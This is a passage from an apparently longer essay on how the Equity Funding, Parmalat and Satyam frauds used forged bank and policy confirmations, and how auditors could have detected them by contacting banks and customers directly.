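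The auditors missed the mismatch partly because, until 1972, different firms audited the parent and its subsidiary, Equity Funding Life. Haskins & Sells, which audited the subsidiary, thought the best proof that the policyholders existed was that their premiums kept appearing in the accounts between the two companies, but the parent wrote those entries. Seidman & Seidman took over both audits for 1972 and still missed the mismatch.

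### The bank in Chicago

The mismatch caused trouble inside the company, because related companies have to settle what they owe each other. At the end of 1971 the parent sent Equity Funding Life $16 million in real cash and recorded the payment as an investment. By the end of 1972 Equity Funding Life's books showed that the parent owed it $24 million, which the parent claimed to pay with bonds that did not exist.

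American National Bank and Trust, a real bank in Chicago, supposedly held the bonds, and the auditors, Seidman & Seidman, wanted it to confirm this. Conspirators rented an office at another Chicago address under the name "American National Trust" and sent letters there addressed to "American National Bank" so that postal workers would get used to delivering them. The conspirators prepared the auditors' request, addressed it to the false branch, and handed it to the auditors to mail.

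An Equity Funding officer flew to Chicago to receive the letter, but it didn't arrive for several days. According to the trustee's account, which the AICPA committee quoted, the conspirators were terrified that the post office had delivered it to the real bank. In fact, the auditors had forgotten to mail it. When it finally arrived, the officer apparently signed it and sent it back to the auditors as the bank's confirmation.

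The auditors had mailed the request themselves and received the reply directly, two of the main safeguards in the procedure, but they had let the company write the address. The deception had taken months to prepare, and it would have failed if they had looked up the bank in a Chicago telephone directory.

### Auditors who helped

In 1975 a jury convicted three of Equity Funding's auditors, Julian Weiner, Marvin Lichtig and Solomon Block, of securities fraud and false filings, so not all of the auditors should be treated as victims. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdicts in *United States of America v. Julian S. H. Weiner* (1978).

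Weiner's small firm had audited the parent company since 1961 and joined Seidman & Seidman in 1972. Lichtig bought shares in Equity Funding while he was auditing it and then became one of its officers. Block told junior auditors not to pursue questions that would have led them to false records. For the 1969 accounts, an Equity Funding executive told Weiner that the company could cover a shortfall in the loan list if nobody added up the list. Staff then added $2 million to the total without listing any loans to support it.

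The Ninth Circuit also found nothing in the auditors' papers to show that they had asked for confirmation of the loans the company financed itself, which included the false ones. This is consistent with the story of the 2,000 customers, because that story comes from the 1972 audit and the convictions concerned earlier years. In those years the company's staff often didn't bother to forge supporting papers, because the men in charge of the audit were not going to ask for them.

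The AICPA committee believed that customary checks, properly done, would have given reasonable assurance of finding the fraud, and the ledger and loan file alone make that easy to believe. The fraud's going undetected before 1972 is therefore weak evidence that Equity Funding's forgeries were good. The 1972 forgeries are more useful evidence because they had to satisfy a larger audit firm that was at least trying some of the right tests.

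### What the ledger left out

All of these checks began with something the company claimed to have, but Equity Funding also left a debt off its books. In 1969 it borrowed about $9.1 million through an international brokerage firm and recorded the money as customers' loan repayments. This made part of the false loan balance look collected.

Sampling the ledger could not have revealed this debt, because the company had left it out. An inspector who sampled an AI laboratory's records would likewise miss any computers the laboratory had hidden by omitting them. The lender exposed the debt when it read Equity Funding's published accounts and asked why its loan was missing. In 1970 the company added the debt to its books, along with a new false asset of the same size, a supposed loan to Grandson, its secret shell company in Liechtenstein.

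The lender had an advantage over the auditors because it knew about one transaction that had to appear in the accounts and needed only to look for it. Anyone who had done business with Equity Funding could have made a similar check, and one insurance company had published the figures.

Equity Funding told investors in a prospectus that it had sold $226.3 million of life insurance in 1966. It said most of this was policies from Pennsylvania Life, an insurer it did not own. Pennsylvania Life reported in its own prospectus that Equity Funding had sold $58.6 million of its policies. Even if "most" meant barely more than half, Equity Funding was claiming at least $54 million of sales that Pennsylvania Life had not recorded.

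Both documents were public, so a reader could find the difference without access to Equity Funding's files. The hard part was thinking of the other company that had to have recorded the same sales. As far as Robertson could tell, no auditor or regulator noticed the difference until the financial weekly Barron's reported it in April 1973, after the company had failed. Two companies may count sales a little differently, for example by including policies that customers cancel early, but that would hardly explain a gap this large.

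### How it ended in March 1973

An earlier warning came late in 1971, when a lawyer told the SEC's Los Angeles office that Equity Funding might be misstating its assets. The SEC questioned current and former financial officers, who reported nothing improper. At least one of them had withheld what he knew and apparently tried to extort money from the company for his silence, according to testimony by the SEC's chairman, which has his staff's daily record attached (Garrett, 1973, *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*).

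In February 1973 Equity Funding fired Ronald Secrist, who had worked at two of its insurance subsidiaries. The next month went as follows:

- March 7: Secrist told the New York State Insurance Department about the false policies. He also told Raymond Dirks, a New York analyst who specialized in insurance stocks.
- March 9: A California insurance official passed a vague version to the SEC, mentioning overstated assets and delays in paying customers. An SEC lawyer suggested waiting until the next year to inspect the company if the informant could not give details, because more staff would be available then.
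- March 12: Two Illinois insurance examiners arrived at Equity Funding's offices without notice, claiming to be on a routine visit. Levin had once worked for their department and knew that it normally gave notice. A California examiner joined them a few days later.
- March 23: William Blundell, who ran the Wall Street Journal's Los Angeles office, called the SEC about the rumors.
- March 24 and 25: Over the weekend, employees tried to mix the false policies in with the real ones so that investigators could not tell how many there were.
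- March 27: Dirks and two former employees gave statements to the SEC. Stanley Goldblum, Equity Funding's chairman, publicly denied the rumors. The share price had fallen from $25.38 on March 16 to $14.38, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading.
- March 29: Three employees told Seidman & Seidman what they knew. Goldblum's lawyer said that his client would not sign a sworn denial for the SEC.
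- March 30: The Illinois examiners went to American National Bank and Trust and learned that it had never held the $24.6 million of bonds. That evening California officials seized Equity Funding Life.
- April 1: The directors met on a Sunday, and Goldblum, Levin and the chief financial officer resigned. The auditors reported that they had telephoned people listed as policyholders in suspicious blocks of insurance. Of the 35 they reached, only six confirmed their policies.
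- April 5: Equity Funding filed for bankruptcy.

Secrist's story was difficult to judge when it first spread. *In the Matter of The Boston Company Institutional Investors, Inc* (Markun, 1978), an SEC judge's decision about investors who sold after hearing from Dirks, describes what Dirks passed on. It included reports of coached replies to auditors' letters and a claim that staff would give state examiners 50 real policy files and make up another 50. Much of it fits what investigators later found. But Dirks also passed on a claim that Haskins & Sells had dropped the company because it disliked what was going on there. When one of the investors telephoned Haskins & Sells, the firm said that Seidman & Seidman had replaced it and that it had heard no rumors of fraud.

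By March 30, the examiners had spent 18 days inside the company without finding a false policy. "We had nothing but stories," said Larry Baker, the California official who led the seizure. Then one visit to a bank and a few dozen phone calls produced better evidence than all the work in the company's offices. The examiners needed Secrist's tip to begin, but they could have known where the bonds were supposed to be without it.

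### Five telephone calls

An auditor could have made similar calls at the end of 1972, without a tip and without calling 35 people. About $1.1 billion of Equity Funding Life's $3.2 billion of insurance was genuine, or 34%. Suppose an auditor picked five policies at random and reached the supposed holders without the company's help. If 34% of the policies were genuine, the chance that all five would be was:

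0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.005

That is about once in 200 tries. In the rest, the auditor would have reached at least one person who had no such policy.

This assumes that false policies made up the same share of all policies by number as by value. If the false policies were larger than average, there were fewer of them and the test would be somewhat weaker. The auditor could avoid the problem by making each policy's chance of selection proportional to its value, so that a $50,000 policy was twice as likely to be chosen as a $25,000 one.

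Five calls are enough only because the fraud was so large. If a tenth of the insurance had been false, all five calls would have reached holders of genuine policies 59% of the time, and the auditor would have needed 29 calls for a 95% chance of reaching at least one false policy. The six confirmations out of 35 are also a poor guide to Equity Funding Life as a whole, because the auditors chose people from suspicious blocks.

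The calculation depends on reaching the policyholders. After the collapse, Touche Ross wrote to everyone on Equity Funding Life's list of policyholders, which took about eight staff several months. Many people with valid policies never replied, though Grosman had expected an excellent response because the scandal had been all over the news and the customers' own insurance was at stake. So an auditor who writes to five policyholders and hears from two cannot count the other three policies as either false or genuine, and has to reach those policyholders another way.

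## Sending the question to the bank yourself: Parmalat's forged letter

Equity Funding's auditors wrote to an address the company had given them to ask about its bonds, and a company officer apparently signed the reply. Thirty years later the accounting firm Grant Thornton prepared a question for Bank of America about money that the Italian food group Parmalat claimed to keep there. The reply, which confirmed about €3.95 billion, was also a forgery. In December 2003 the firm asked again. The bank answered that there was no such account, and Parmalat was insolvent about a week later.

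### How a milk company came to need false cash

Calisto Tanzi founded Parmalat near Parma in 1961 and built it on milk that keeps for months without refrigeration. By 2003 it had about 36,000 employees in 30 countries. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures*, a law journal article written soon after Parmalat's collapse, reports that the company had spent years expanding into crowded markets with thin profits while supporting a football club and the Tanzi family's travel businesses. When Parmalat joined the Milan stock exchange in 1990, it had already lost much of its capital, according to a judgment by Italy's highest court of appeal, the Corte di Cassazione (*Cassazione Penale, sez. V, 20 luglio 2011, n. 28932*, 2011).

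Luciano Del Soldato, one of Parmalat's last finance chiefs, told investigators that staff had adjusted the accounts since the 1980s by selling worthless assets to offshore companies that the group owned. Suppose Parmalat lost €100 million in Brazil. In simplified form, it could hide the loss like this:

1. Parmalat "sells" a worthless trademark to its offshore company for €100 million, which cancels the loss.
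2. The offshore company now owes Parmalat €100 million. But the group's published accounts treat all its companies as one business, so debts between them cancel out. The offshore company needs an asset that seems to come from outside the group.
3. It invents a €100 million sale to an outside customer, who supposedly owes it the money.
4. The customer never pays. Before the debt starts to look old, the offshore company records a payment into a bank account that does not exist.

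In 1999 Parmalat moved the business of three such companies to a new one in the Cayman Islands, Bonlat Financing Corporation, according to Time's *How It All Went So Sour*. Bonlat's worthless assets came to $2 billion by the end of 2001 and $7 billion a year later. Its supposed bank account made up a large part of these assets.

The timing mattered because Italian law required Parmalat to change its main auditor in 1999. Deloitte & Touche took over that role, but Grant Thornton, the previous auditor, continued to audit some of the subsidiaries, including Bonlat. Del Soldato claimed that two Grant Thornton partners had suggested setting up Bonlat. The partners denied taking part in the fraud.

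### The letter of March 6, 2003

At Equity Funding, staff had apparently forged supporting papers only when auditors asked for them, whereas Parmalat's staff forged theirs every quarter. Fausto Tonna, the finance chief until spring 2003, and his colleagues estimated how much debt Bonlat had built up. Del Soldato worked out what results the group needed to report, and a small team made documents to match. Tonna said they had picked Bank of America at random and forged its papers with a scanner, a computer and a printer.

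The letter that satisfied Grant Thornton had the date March 6, 2003, and Bank of America's letterhead. It listed three accounts, which American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* describes:

- a demand deposit (ordinary cash) of $336 million
- a securities deposit of $849 million
- a second securities deposit of $3.54 billion

These add up to about $4.7 billion, slightly less than the $4.9 billion that most reports gave as the dollar value of the €3.95 billion. So more than nine tenths of the "cash" was supposed to be in securities. Auditors could have asked which securities they were and who had issued them, and the forgers would have had to invent much more.

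The letter was signed in the name of Agnes Belgrave, who worked in the New York office that was supposed to receive the request. She said she had never signed it. Grant Thornton relied on the letter to approve Bonlat's 2002 accounts, according to the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, a summary of the American regulator's lawsuit.

### Who posted the request?

Bonlat told Grant Thornton about the three accounts and gave it permission to ask the bank about them. The firm prepared a request, but it is unclear who posted it. American Banker reported that the firm might have posted it itself or let Bonlat do so, and the Corte di Cassazione's judgment does not settle the question. A reply arrived three months later.

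Bank of America said the request never arrived. If that is true, the auditors probably did not post it to the right address themselves, because a letter to a large New York bank seldom gets lost. The forger's choice of Belgrave also fits with someone at Parmalat having held the request, because a forger who knew the real letter was on its way to her office would have had to worry that she would answer it. Tonna and Del Soldato testified that all information for the auditors passed under Tanzi's control.

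None of this proves that Parmalat posted the letter. The bank had an interest in denying that it had received and ignored a question about $4.7 billion, and Bonlat already knew where the request was going because it had authorized the request. But Grant Thornton could have caught the forgery without settling this. It could have telephoned the bank during the three months it waited for an answer, and after March 6 it had a named person to ask for.

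### Borrowing with billions in the bank

Investors could see something odd in Parmalat's borrowing without knowing where its cash was supposed to be. According to the Italian Senate's report *Sui rapporti tra il sistema delle imprese, i mercati finanziari* (2004), Parmalat issued bonds 32 times from 1997, raising about €7 billion. In April 2002 the company agreed to pay 6% on €306 million of bonds while its accounts showed €1.4 billion in cash.

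Parmalat told Standard & Poor's, which rated its debt, that it borrowed while holding cash because borrowing saved tax and newer bonds let it repay its debts later. Companies do sometimes borrow for such reasons, so the borrowing was a reason to ask questions but didn't prove fraud. But if the cash earned three percentage points less than Parmalat paid on its debts, keeping €3.95 billion of it would have cost nearly €120 million a year.

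In 1999 Bonlat recorded a supposed sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. Tonna himself recognized that this would have been 60 gallons of milk for every person in Cuba, or more than half a liter a day for a year.

A country can drink that much milk, so the sale was physically possible, unlike ZZZZ Best's carpet, which was too large for its building. But the milk would have filled roughly 15,000 to 20,000 shipping containers, and ports, shipping companies and the Cuban importer would all have had records of them. Bonlat was also an odd seller, because it was a finance company and had supposedly bought the milk from Camfield, a shell company in Singapore. Camfield's chief executive on paper was Angelo Ugolotti, the switchboard operator at Parmalat's offices, who did not know he had been given the title.

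Giovanni Bonici, who ran Bonlat, signed papers for later deals in powdered milk. When he asked for copies of the papers and the delivery notes, Del Soldato refused.

### Nine months of questions to Parmalat

On February 26, 2003, Parmalat announced another bond issue, for €500 million. Investors wondered why it needed the money when it claimed to have about €3.2 billion in cash and liquid investments. The next day Parmalat withdrew the offer and threatened to sue anyone who damaged its reputation.

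Consob, which regulates the Italian stock market, began asking Parmalat for explanations. It asked again in July and got a reply that reassured investors, and the share price rose. On September 22 Consob demanded documents about the cash at Bank of America and about Epicurum, a Cayman fund in which Parmalat claimed to have invested about €500 million. The Corte di Cassazione found that Parmalat had answered every such request with false information.

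The Epicurum fund was another invention. Storelli reports that Parmalat had paid for its share with debts owed by the Tanzi family's travel businesses, so the fund had no cash to give back. On October 31 Deloitte announced that it could not approve Parmalat's accounts because it knew too little about the investment. To quiet the doubts, Parmalat promised on November 12 to take its money out.

Parmalat could not keep that promise with a forged letter, because it now had to produce money. On December 8 it admitted that Epicurum had not paid. The same day it failed to repay €150 million of bonds, less than 4% of what it claimed to have at Bank of America. The Taipei Times reported that it paid four days late. An auditor who doubts a large balance can run a similar test on a smaller scale by asking the company to move part of the money to an account at another bank, then checking with the second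 bank that it arrived.

On the afternoon of December 8, Tanzi privately admitted to Luciano Silingardi, a friend on the board, that Epicurum had no money and that Parmalat had no other cash. The next day, according to the SEC, his son told a New York investment firm that the cash in the accounts was not there. Yet on December 10, Tanzi gave Consob's chairman fresh reassurances.

Consob had also been pressing Grant Thornton, which finally wrote to Bank of America again. The bank replied in a three-line fax that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the letter of March 6 was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*.

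Accounts of the case disagree about when the fax arrived. Storelli dates it to December 9, while the Corte di Cassazione gives December 19 in one passage and December 17 in another. The best evidence is for December 17, the date in Parmalat's statement announcing the news two days later. December 9 is hard to reconcile with Grant Thornton's claim that it told Consob and prosecutors at once, because Consob did not report the matter to prosecutors until December 19. The mistake may come from the son's admission to the New York firm, which happened on December 9.

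Someone at the bank may have known before Grant Thornton did that the account did not exist. *Bank of America aware of Parmalat's woes*, a Reuters story reposted by NBC News Clone, reports that the bank's representative in Italy had an employee call New York on December 12 and learned this the same day. The story relies on an unnamed judicial source. If it is right, the bank stayed silent for days while investors kept trading Parmalat's shares and bonds, and one phone call was enough to find out what Consob had been asking Parmalat about since September.

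Bank of America had been in a good position to make that call earlier. It had arranged loans for Parmalat, and in the summer of 2003 it took the company's executives on a four-day tour to meet investors. Its bankers may not have known that the €3.95 billion was supposed to be in their own bank, but they could have asked Parmalat where it was.

### The debts Parmalat left out

Parmalat also hid debts. At the end of September 2003 it reported owing €6.4 billion and left out at least €7.9 billion more, according to the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria, S.p.A* (2004). In January 2004 PricewaterhouseCoopers, the new management's accountants, put the total at about €14.3 billion.

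The false cash also made Parmalat's debts look smaller. Lenders often judge a company by its net debt, which is what it owes minus the cash it holds. Parmalat declared net debt of €1.82 billion, about an eighth of the true figure. Hidden debts made up €7.9 billion of the difference, and the false account at Bank of America made up most of the rest.

The SEC itemized about €6 billion of the hidden debts. In each case someone outside Parmalat should have had a record of what it owed:

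| What Parmalat left out | Amount | Who outside should have had a record |
|---|---|---|
| Debts supposedly held by a company it controlled, apparently including bonds it claimed to have bought back | €3.3 billion | The bondholders, and the banks that passed on their interest |
| Loans recorded as shareholders' money | €1.0 billion | The lenders |
| Customers' debts that it had sold but still had to make good | €0.5 billion | The buyers of those debts |
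| A promise to buy something at a set price | €0.4 billion | Whoever held the promise |
| Bank loans recorded as debts within the group | €0.3 billion | The banks |
| Debts dropped from the accounts during the sale of a Brazilian subsidiary | €0.3 billion | The subsidiary's lenders |
| Supplier bills recorded as paid | €0.2 billion | The suppliers |

Asking about Bonlat's cash would not have revealed these debts. The AICPA committee had thought that auditors could find hidden debts only by writing to nearly every possible creditor, which may be true of supplier bills. Bonds are easier to find because companies sell them publicly. An auditor could have listed Parmalat's bond issues from public announcements and asked the bank that handled each one how much was still outstanding.

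Parmalat claimed to have bought back €2.9 billion of its bonds. Investors still held them, so the company had to keep paying interest. At 6%, that would be about €170 million a year on bonds it supposedly owned.

In the summer of 2003, newspapers reported differences between Parmalat's 2002 accounts and information from Bloomberg, the financial data company. Consob asked Parmalat for details of all its borrowing. Parmalat's false explanation on July 10 convinced the market but not Consob, which kept investigating through August. But Consob was asking the company that was hiding the debts to list them, and it was the lenders who could have corrected the list.

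### Who was to blame

Enrico Bondi, whom the government appointed to run Parmalat after the collapse, argued that its banks and auditors had known about the company's condition and helped to disguise it. He sued many of them and sought $10 billion from Bank of America alone. The banks and auditors replied that Parmalat had tricked them and they were among the biggest victims. Bank of America wrote off $425 million. It also argued that a company that took part in a fraud cannot sue others for the damage, according to JURIST's *Bank of America asks federal court to dismiss Parmalat suit* (2004).

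An American judge, Lewis Kaplan, accepted a version of that argument and dismissed suits against Bank of America and Grant Thornton. He reasoned that Parmalat had raised and spent the money for its own purposes, even if some of its executives meant to steal part of it. Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed* reports that the bank had already paid $100 million to settle another of Bondi's suits. Kaplan was deciding whether Parmalat could sue, so his ruling did not clear the bank or the auditors of doing their work badly. In 2005 he had let investors' fraud claims go ahead against the international organizations of Deloitte and Grant Thornton, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

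Italian courts put most of the blame on Tanzi. In 2008 a Milan court sentenced him to ten years for misleading the market, obstructing Consob and taking part in false audit reports. The Corte di Cassazione cut the sentence to eight years and one month because the time limit had passed for some of the offenses. A court in Parma gave him 18 years in a separate case over the bankruptcy, according to Blitz Quotidiano.

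The Milan court acquitted former Bank of America employees. In 2011 another Milan ruling acquitted Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley of market rigging. L'Unità (2011) reported that the judges had accepted the defense's view that the banks were unwitting instruments.

The 2008 judgment fined Grant Thornton's former Italian firm, by then called Italaudit, €240,000. The Corte di Cassazione described the auditors at both firms as having carried out the false reporting that Tanzi instigated, but also referred to the firms' negligence and incompetence. This makes it hard to tell how far the forged letter deceived Grant Thornton. If the partners on the audit knew the money was missing, the letter served only to put a document in their file, and a rule requiring them to post the request themselves would not have made them want a true answer. Controlling the request protects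 an honest auditor and lets a reviewer see afterward whether the auditor really asked.

### How to put the question to a bank

A bank will normally want its customer's permission before it answers, so the company will know the question is coming. The aim is to stop the company from using that warning to interfere with the exchange.

1. **Find the address yourself.** Use a public register or the bank's own published details, and ignore the company's files and letterheads.
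2. **Leave the amounts blank.** Ask the bank to list every account, security and loan it has for the company and its subsidiaries. Asking only about the three accounts that Bonlat had named could not have turned up a loan that Parmalat had left out.
3. **Send the request yourself.** Post it from your own office and get proof of delivery. With a receipt, nobody would have to guess whether Grant Thornton's first request reached New York.
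4. **Receive the reply yourself.** Treat a reply that the company hands over as something it could have written.
5. **Call back.** Ring the bank on a number you found in the first step, ask for the person who signed, and check each figure. Belgrave could have exposed the letter of March 6 in a minute.
6. **Chase silence quickly.** Call after two weeks, say, to ask whether the request arrived. A forger can use a delay of three months to prepare a reply.

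American standards now require much of this, though a telephone call would have cost no more in 2003.

The procedure still depends on an honest person at the bank. Luca Sala, who had worked on Parmalat's deals at Bank of America in Milan, left in 2003 to work for Parmalat. According to Time, he later admitted taking more than €20 million in commissions for helping to arrange its financing. Nothing in the court record connects him to the forged letter, but an auditor looking for the banker who knew Parmalat best might have ended up asking him. Writing to the department that keeps the account records is safer, as is making the follow-up call to someone who earns nothing from the customer.

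## When two answers conflict: Satyam's bank deposits

Grant Thornton had one letter about Parmalat's missing cash, and it was forged. The auditors of Satyam Computer Services also received forged letters, but some of the company's banks wrote to them directly as well. The auditors still approved accounts that included about $1 billion in nonexistent cash.

Satyam was based in Hyderabad, and its shares traded in India and New York. Price Waterhouse, a group of Indian firms affiliated with PricewaterhouseCoopers, audited it from April 2000. Two partners signed the accounts, S. Gopalakrishnan until March 2007 and then Srinivas Talluri. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the stock market regulator, examined their work in detail in its January 2018 order, *In the Matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors*.

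### How false sales became false cash

A genuine Satyam invoice left records in several computer programs. One gave the project a number, others recorded who worked on it and for how many hours, and a billing program calculated the charge from those hours. The invoicing system then produced the invoice. If the billing program was down or its data was incomplete, staff with an administrator's login could load the figures straight from a spreadsheet.

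SEBI found that 7,561 false invoices had entered the system through this shortcut. They looked so much like real ones that even the Satyam finance executive who had helped to identify them could not tell the two kinds apart when the auditors' lawyers showed him examples. But the false ones had no trail in the earlier programs. Another 27 invoices billed $58 million for software products to seven nonexistent companies, including Cellnet Inc. and eCare Inc.

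Satyam forged bank statements, as Parmalat did, to make the invoices look paid. It then claimed to have put much of the false cash in fixed deposits, which a bank holds for a set period and pays interest on, and showed the auditors forged receipts. It also recorded false interest on these deposits, which further inflated its profit.

This was easier than ZZZZ Best's circle of payments because no money had to move, but the false cash kept piling up. According to its chairman's later confession, Satyam reported sales of ₹2,700 crore (a crore is ten million rupees) for the three months to September 2008, when the real figure was ₹2,112 crore. Its reported operating profit was ₹649 crore, when the real one was ₹61 crore. Sales and profit were both overstated by ₹588 crore, because a false sale has no costs, and the false cash grew by the same amount in that quarter alone. By then cash made up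 about 70% of the company's reported assets.

The regulators give different lengths for the fraud. The SEC (2011) charged Satyam with overstating its revenue, income and cash by more than $1 billion over five years, using more than 6,000 false invoices, while SEBI's case went back to 2001. The PCAOB (2011) put the false cash at about $1 billion, and SEBI put it at ₹5,040 crore, which is roughly the same.

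SEBI and the SEC were counting from different starting points. SEBI dated the first false bank balances to 2001 and the false invoices to at least as far back as 2003, so the SEC's five years roughly match the period of the false invoices. The invoice counts probably differ because they cover different sets of invoices. The invoicing system held 7,561 false invoices, of which 6,603 reached the ledger and added ₹4,747 crore to sales. The SEC described its 6,000 as invoices made for use in the ledger.

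### Two letters from one bank

At the end of September 2008, Satyam's books showed ₹3,318 crore in fixed deposits at five banks. The banks later told SEBI they had held less than ₹10 crore. The last column shows how often each bank had answered the auditors directly in the six quarters from June 2007 to September 2008.

| Bank | Satyam's books (₹ crore) | Bank's own figure (₹ crore) | Direct replies in six quarters |
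|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank | 613.32 | 1.32 | 1 |
| HDFC Bank | 704.16 | 0 | 1 |
| HSBC | 798.95 | 0 | 5 |
| ICICI Bank | 725.30 | 0 | 1 |
| BNP Paribas | 476.64 | 8.64 | 5 |
| Total | 3,318.37 | 9.96 | 13 of 30 |

Each quarter a Price Waterhouse manager signed requests to the banks and gave them to Satyam to send. Some replies came directly to the auditors, and Satyam handed over others. SEBI's investigators alleged that the direct replies gave the true balances, and that the auditors ignored those replies and relied on the ones from Satyam because they matched the company's books.

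Price Waterhouse denied ignoring anything and said it had added the letters together. For September 2008, BNP Paribas had written directly to confirm ₹8.64 crore, and a letter that came through Satyam confirmed ₹468 crore. The sum, ₹476.64 crore, matched the books exactly. The auditors had assumed that the two letters came from different branches holding different kinds of deposit.

If that is true, the forgery was cleverer than it looks, because the forger left out the real ₹8.64 crore and the false letter seemed to supply the rest of the bank's answer. A false letter for the full ₹476.64 crore would have contradicted the real one, or made the total too high if the auditors had added the two.

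SEBI did not clearly settle whether the auditors had ignored the direct letters or added their balances to the total, but it thought the branch explanation "defies logic and prudence". Price Waterhouse had never received direct letters from two branches of the same bank, and nothing on the letters from Satyam suggested that they covered only one branch. HSBC's case is even harder to explain, because the bank replied directly in September 2008, when it held no fixed deposits for Satyam, while Satyam's books claimed ₹799 crore there.

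The auditors could have seen the pattern by sorting the letters by how they arrived. If the investigators were right, the letters sent directly by the banks showed little or nothing, while those that came through Satyam showed hundreds of crores. One bank might have given such conflicting answers by accident, but it is unlikely that five did.

The letters from Satyam had other faults. They gave a single total for each bank, although the books listed more than 20 deposits at each and the auditors had asked for the details. One letter from ICICI Bank did not name Satyam. A member of the audit team testified that they had asked Satyam's officials why the other branches had not replied directly, "but this was not pursued". The team relied instead on the deposit receipts, which were also forged. All five banks later told SEBI that they had not sent the letters.

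### Checks that led back to Satyam

The largest balance was supposedly in a current account at the New York branch of Bank of Baroda, an Indian bank. Satyam's books showed it rising from ₹543 crore in June 2007 to ₹1,783 crore in September 2008. The true balance was ₹51 crore or less at the end of every quarter in that period.

The branch told SEBI that it had never received a request from Price Waterhouse, whose audits had covered 34 quarters. The auditors' files held confirmations for only 12 of those quarters. SEBI concluded that these were photocopies of emails that Satyam had supplied. Yet the auditors had written directly to other banks where Satyam kept little or no money.

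A manager on the audit testified instead that the team had first written to the branch on an Indian form, got no answer, and, after learning that American banks used a different form, sent that one. But Price Waterhouse could not produce a copy of any such request. The manager also said that a Satyam employee in New Jersey had dealt with the bank and passed on its statements.

The auditors mainly tested this account by comparing Satyam's ledger with a reconciliation that Satyam had prepared (a list explaining any differences between the ledger and the bank statement). They then compared the reconciliation with monthly bank statements that Satyam had given them. According to SEBI's investigators, those statements came by internal courier from the chairman's office and contained extra receipts. The investigators said the branch also emailed true daily statements, which Satyam's accounts staff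 printed and filed. SEBI accepted that it could not show the auditors had known about the daily statements.

Asking customers could have exposed the false invoices, but the auditors got almost no replies:

| Quarter ending | Customers asked | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 22 | 0 |
| March 2007 | 15 | 0 |
| September 2007 | 16 | 1 |

The letters the auditors sent to customers in March 2007 were a weak check because no reply counted as agreement, even from a customer that supposedly owed $7.7 million. After September 2007 the auditors stopped sending letters and instead looked for customers' later payments in bank statements supplied by Satyam. The same forged statements were therefore used as evidence for both the cash and the sales.

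Satyam also received ₹1,425 crore in 2007 and 2008 that it never entered in its ledger, and its chairman later admitted to ₹1,230 crore of unrecorded debt. Complete statements obtained directly from the banks would have revealed the unrecorded deposits and shown that the customer payments were missing, so one request could have tested both existence and completeness.

### Price Waterhouse's defense and the rulings

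Price Waterhouse argued that it had no reason to be suspicious. Satyam had a strong reputation for good management, and similar Indian companies held just as much cash. The forged letters were signed and on bank letterhead. Banks were often slow to answer auditors, a problem that India's central bank and its institute of accountants later acknowledged. Talluri added that his team had sampled some of the false invoices, and that he would hardly have allowed this if he had known about the fraud.

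Some of this is persuasive. SEBI agreed that banks had no standard format for their replies and that the false invoices looked genuine. It also dropped the charge about the hidden ₹1,425 crore because the investigators had not explained how an auditor would have found it.

The banks' slow replies are a weaker excuse, because SEBI found no evidence that the auditors had ever followed up with a bank to get a direct reply. Price Waterhouse's own manual warned that a client who handled the letters might hold back those "which they know will reveal discrepancies".

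In settlements with American regulators in April 2011, five Price Waterhouse firms agreed to pay the SEC $6 million, and two of them agreed to pay the PCAOB another $1.5 million. The SEC (2011) found that the firms' staff "routinely relinquished control" of bank confirmations to their clients, so Satyam had not needed to persuade its auditors to depart from their usual practice. The PCAOB noted that the auditors had broken their own audit plan by letting Satyam send the requests and return the answers.

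In 2018 SEBI went further and inferred that the auditors had been involved in the fraud, because it thought the lapses were too many and had lasted too long to be carelessness. It barred the Price Waterhouse firms from auditing listed companies for two years and the two partners for three years. It also ordered them to give up about ₹13 crore in gains, plus interest.

In September 2019 the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI's decisions, overturned the bans. Its ruling, *Appeal No. 6 of 2018* (2019), relied on an earlier Bombay High Court ruling that SEBI could act against the auditors only if they had knowingly taken part in the fraud. The tribunal required direct evidence of this and found "no shred" of it, according to Outlook Business' *SAT Gives Major Relief To PwC In Satyam Computers’ Audit Case* (2019). The tribunal still allowed SEBI to recover part of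 the money, The Wire reported.

The tribunal agreed with SEBI that the auditors were negligent in failing to ask the banks directly, according to an extract in TaxGuru's *Price Waterhouse & Co. Bangalore LLP & Ors. Vs SEBI*. The tribunal and SEBI disagreed about what the auditors had known and what SEBI could do about it.

SEBI appealed. In November 2019 the Supreme Court of India, in *Securities and Exchange Board of India versus Price Waterhouse and Co* (2019), suspended the tribunal's remarks on SEBI's powers while the case continued. A court record updated in March 2026, eCourtsIndia's *Securities And Exchange Board Of India vs. M. V. Damania And Co*, still listed the appeal as pending. In a separate criminal case, a court in Hyderabad convicted both partners, Satyam's chairman and others in 2015, and they appealed.

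### How the fraud ended

In December 2008 Satyam tried to buy Maytas Infra, a construction company, and Maytas Properties, both linked to the family of Satyam's chairman, Ramalinga Raju. Raju later described the deal as a last attempt to replace false assets with real ones. Satyam would have paid on paper with cash it did not have, and the family could have waited for the actual money. Investors objected, and Satyam called off the purchase.

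On December 23 one of Satyam's independent directors forwarded Gopalakrishnan an email, apparently from a whistleblower, that described the false invoices and bank balances. The director wanted possible solutions at a board audit committee meeting six days later. Satyam canceled the meeting, and four independent directors resigned in the last week of the month. The auditors could have tested the accusation by asking Bank of Baroda for one number, but SEBI found that they had not responded to the warning.

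On January 7, 2009, Raju confessed in an email to SEBI. According to the SEC, he said keeping up the false figures had been "like riding a tiger, not knowing how to get off without being eaten". Satyam's share price fell that day from ₹178.95 to as low as ₹41.05. By January 10, Citibank and BNP Paribas had given SEBI their own figures in writing.

The fraud ended when Raju confessed, perhaps pushed by the failed purchase and the whistleblower's email. No outside record had exposed him, although evidence against him was already in several places, including the auditors' files, which held the banks' direct replies. Satyam's internal auditors had also reported mismatches between the invoicing system and the ledger in early 2007. Satyam's staff marked the problems as settled, and Price Waterhouse said it had not known of the reports.

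### Which answer to believe

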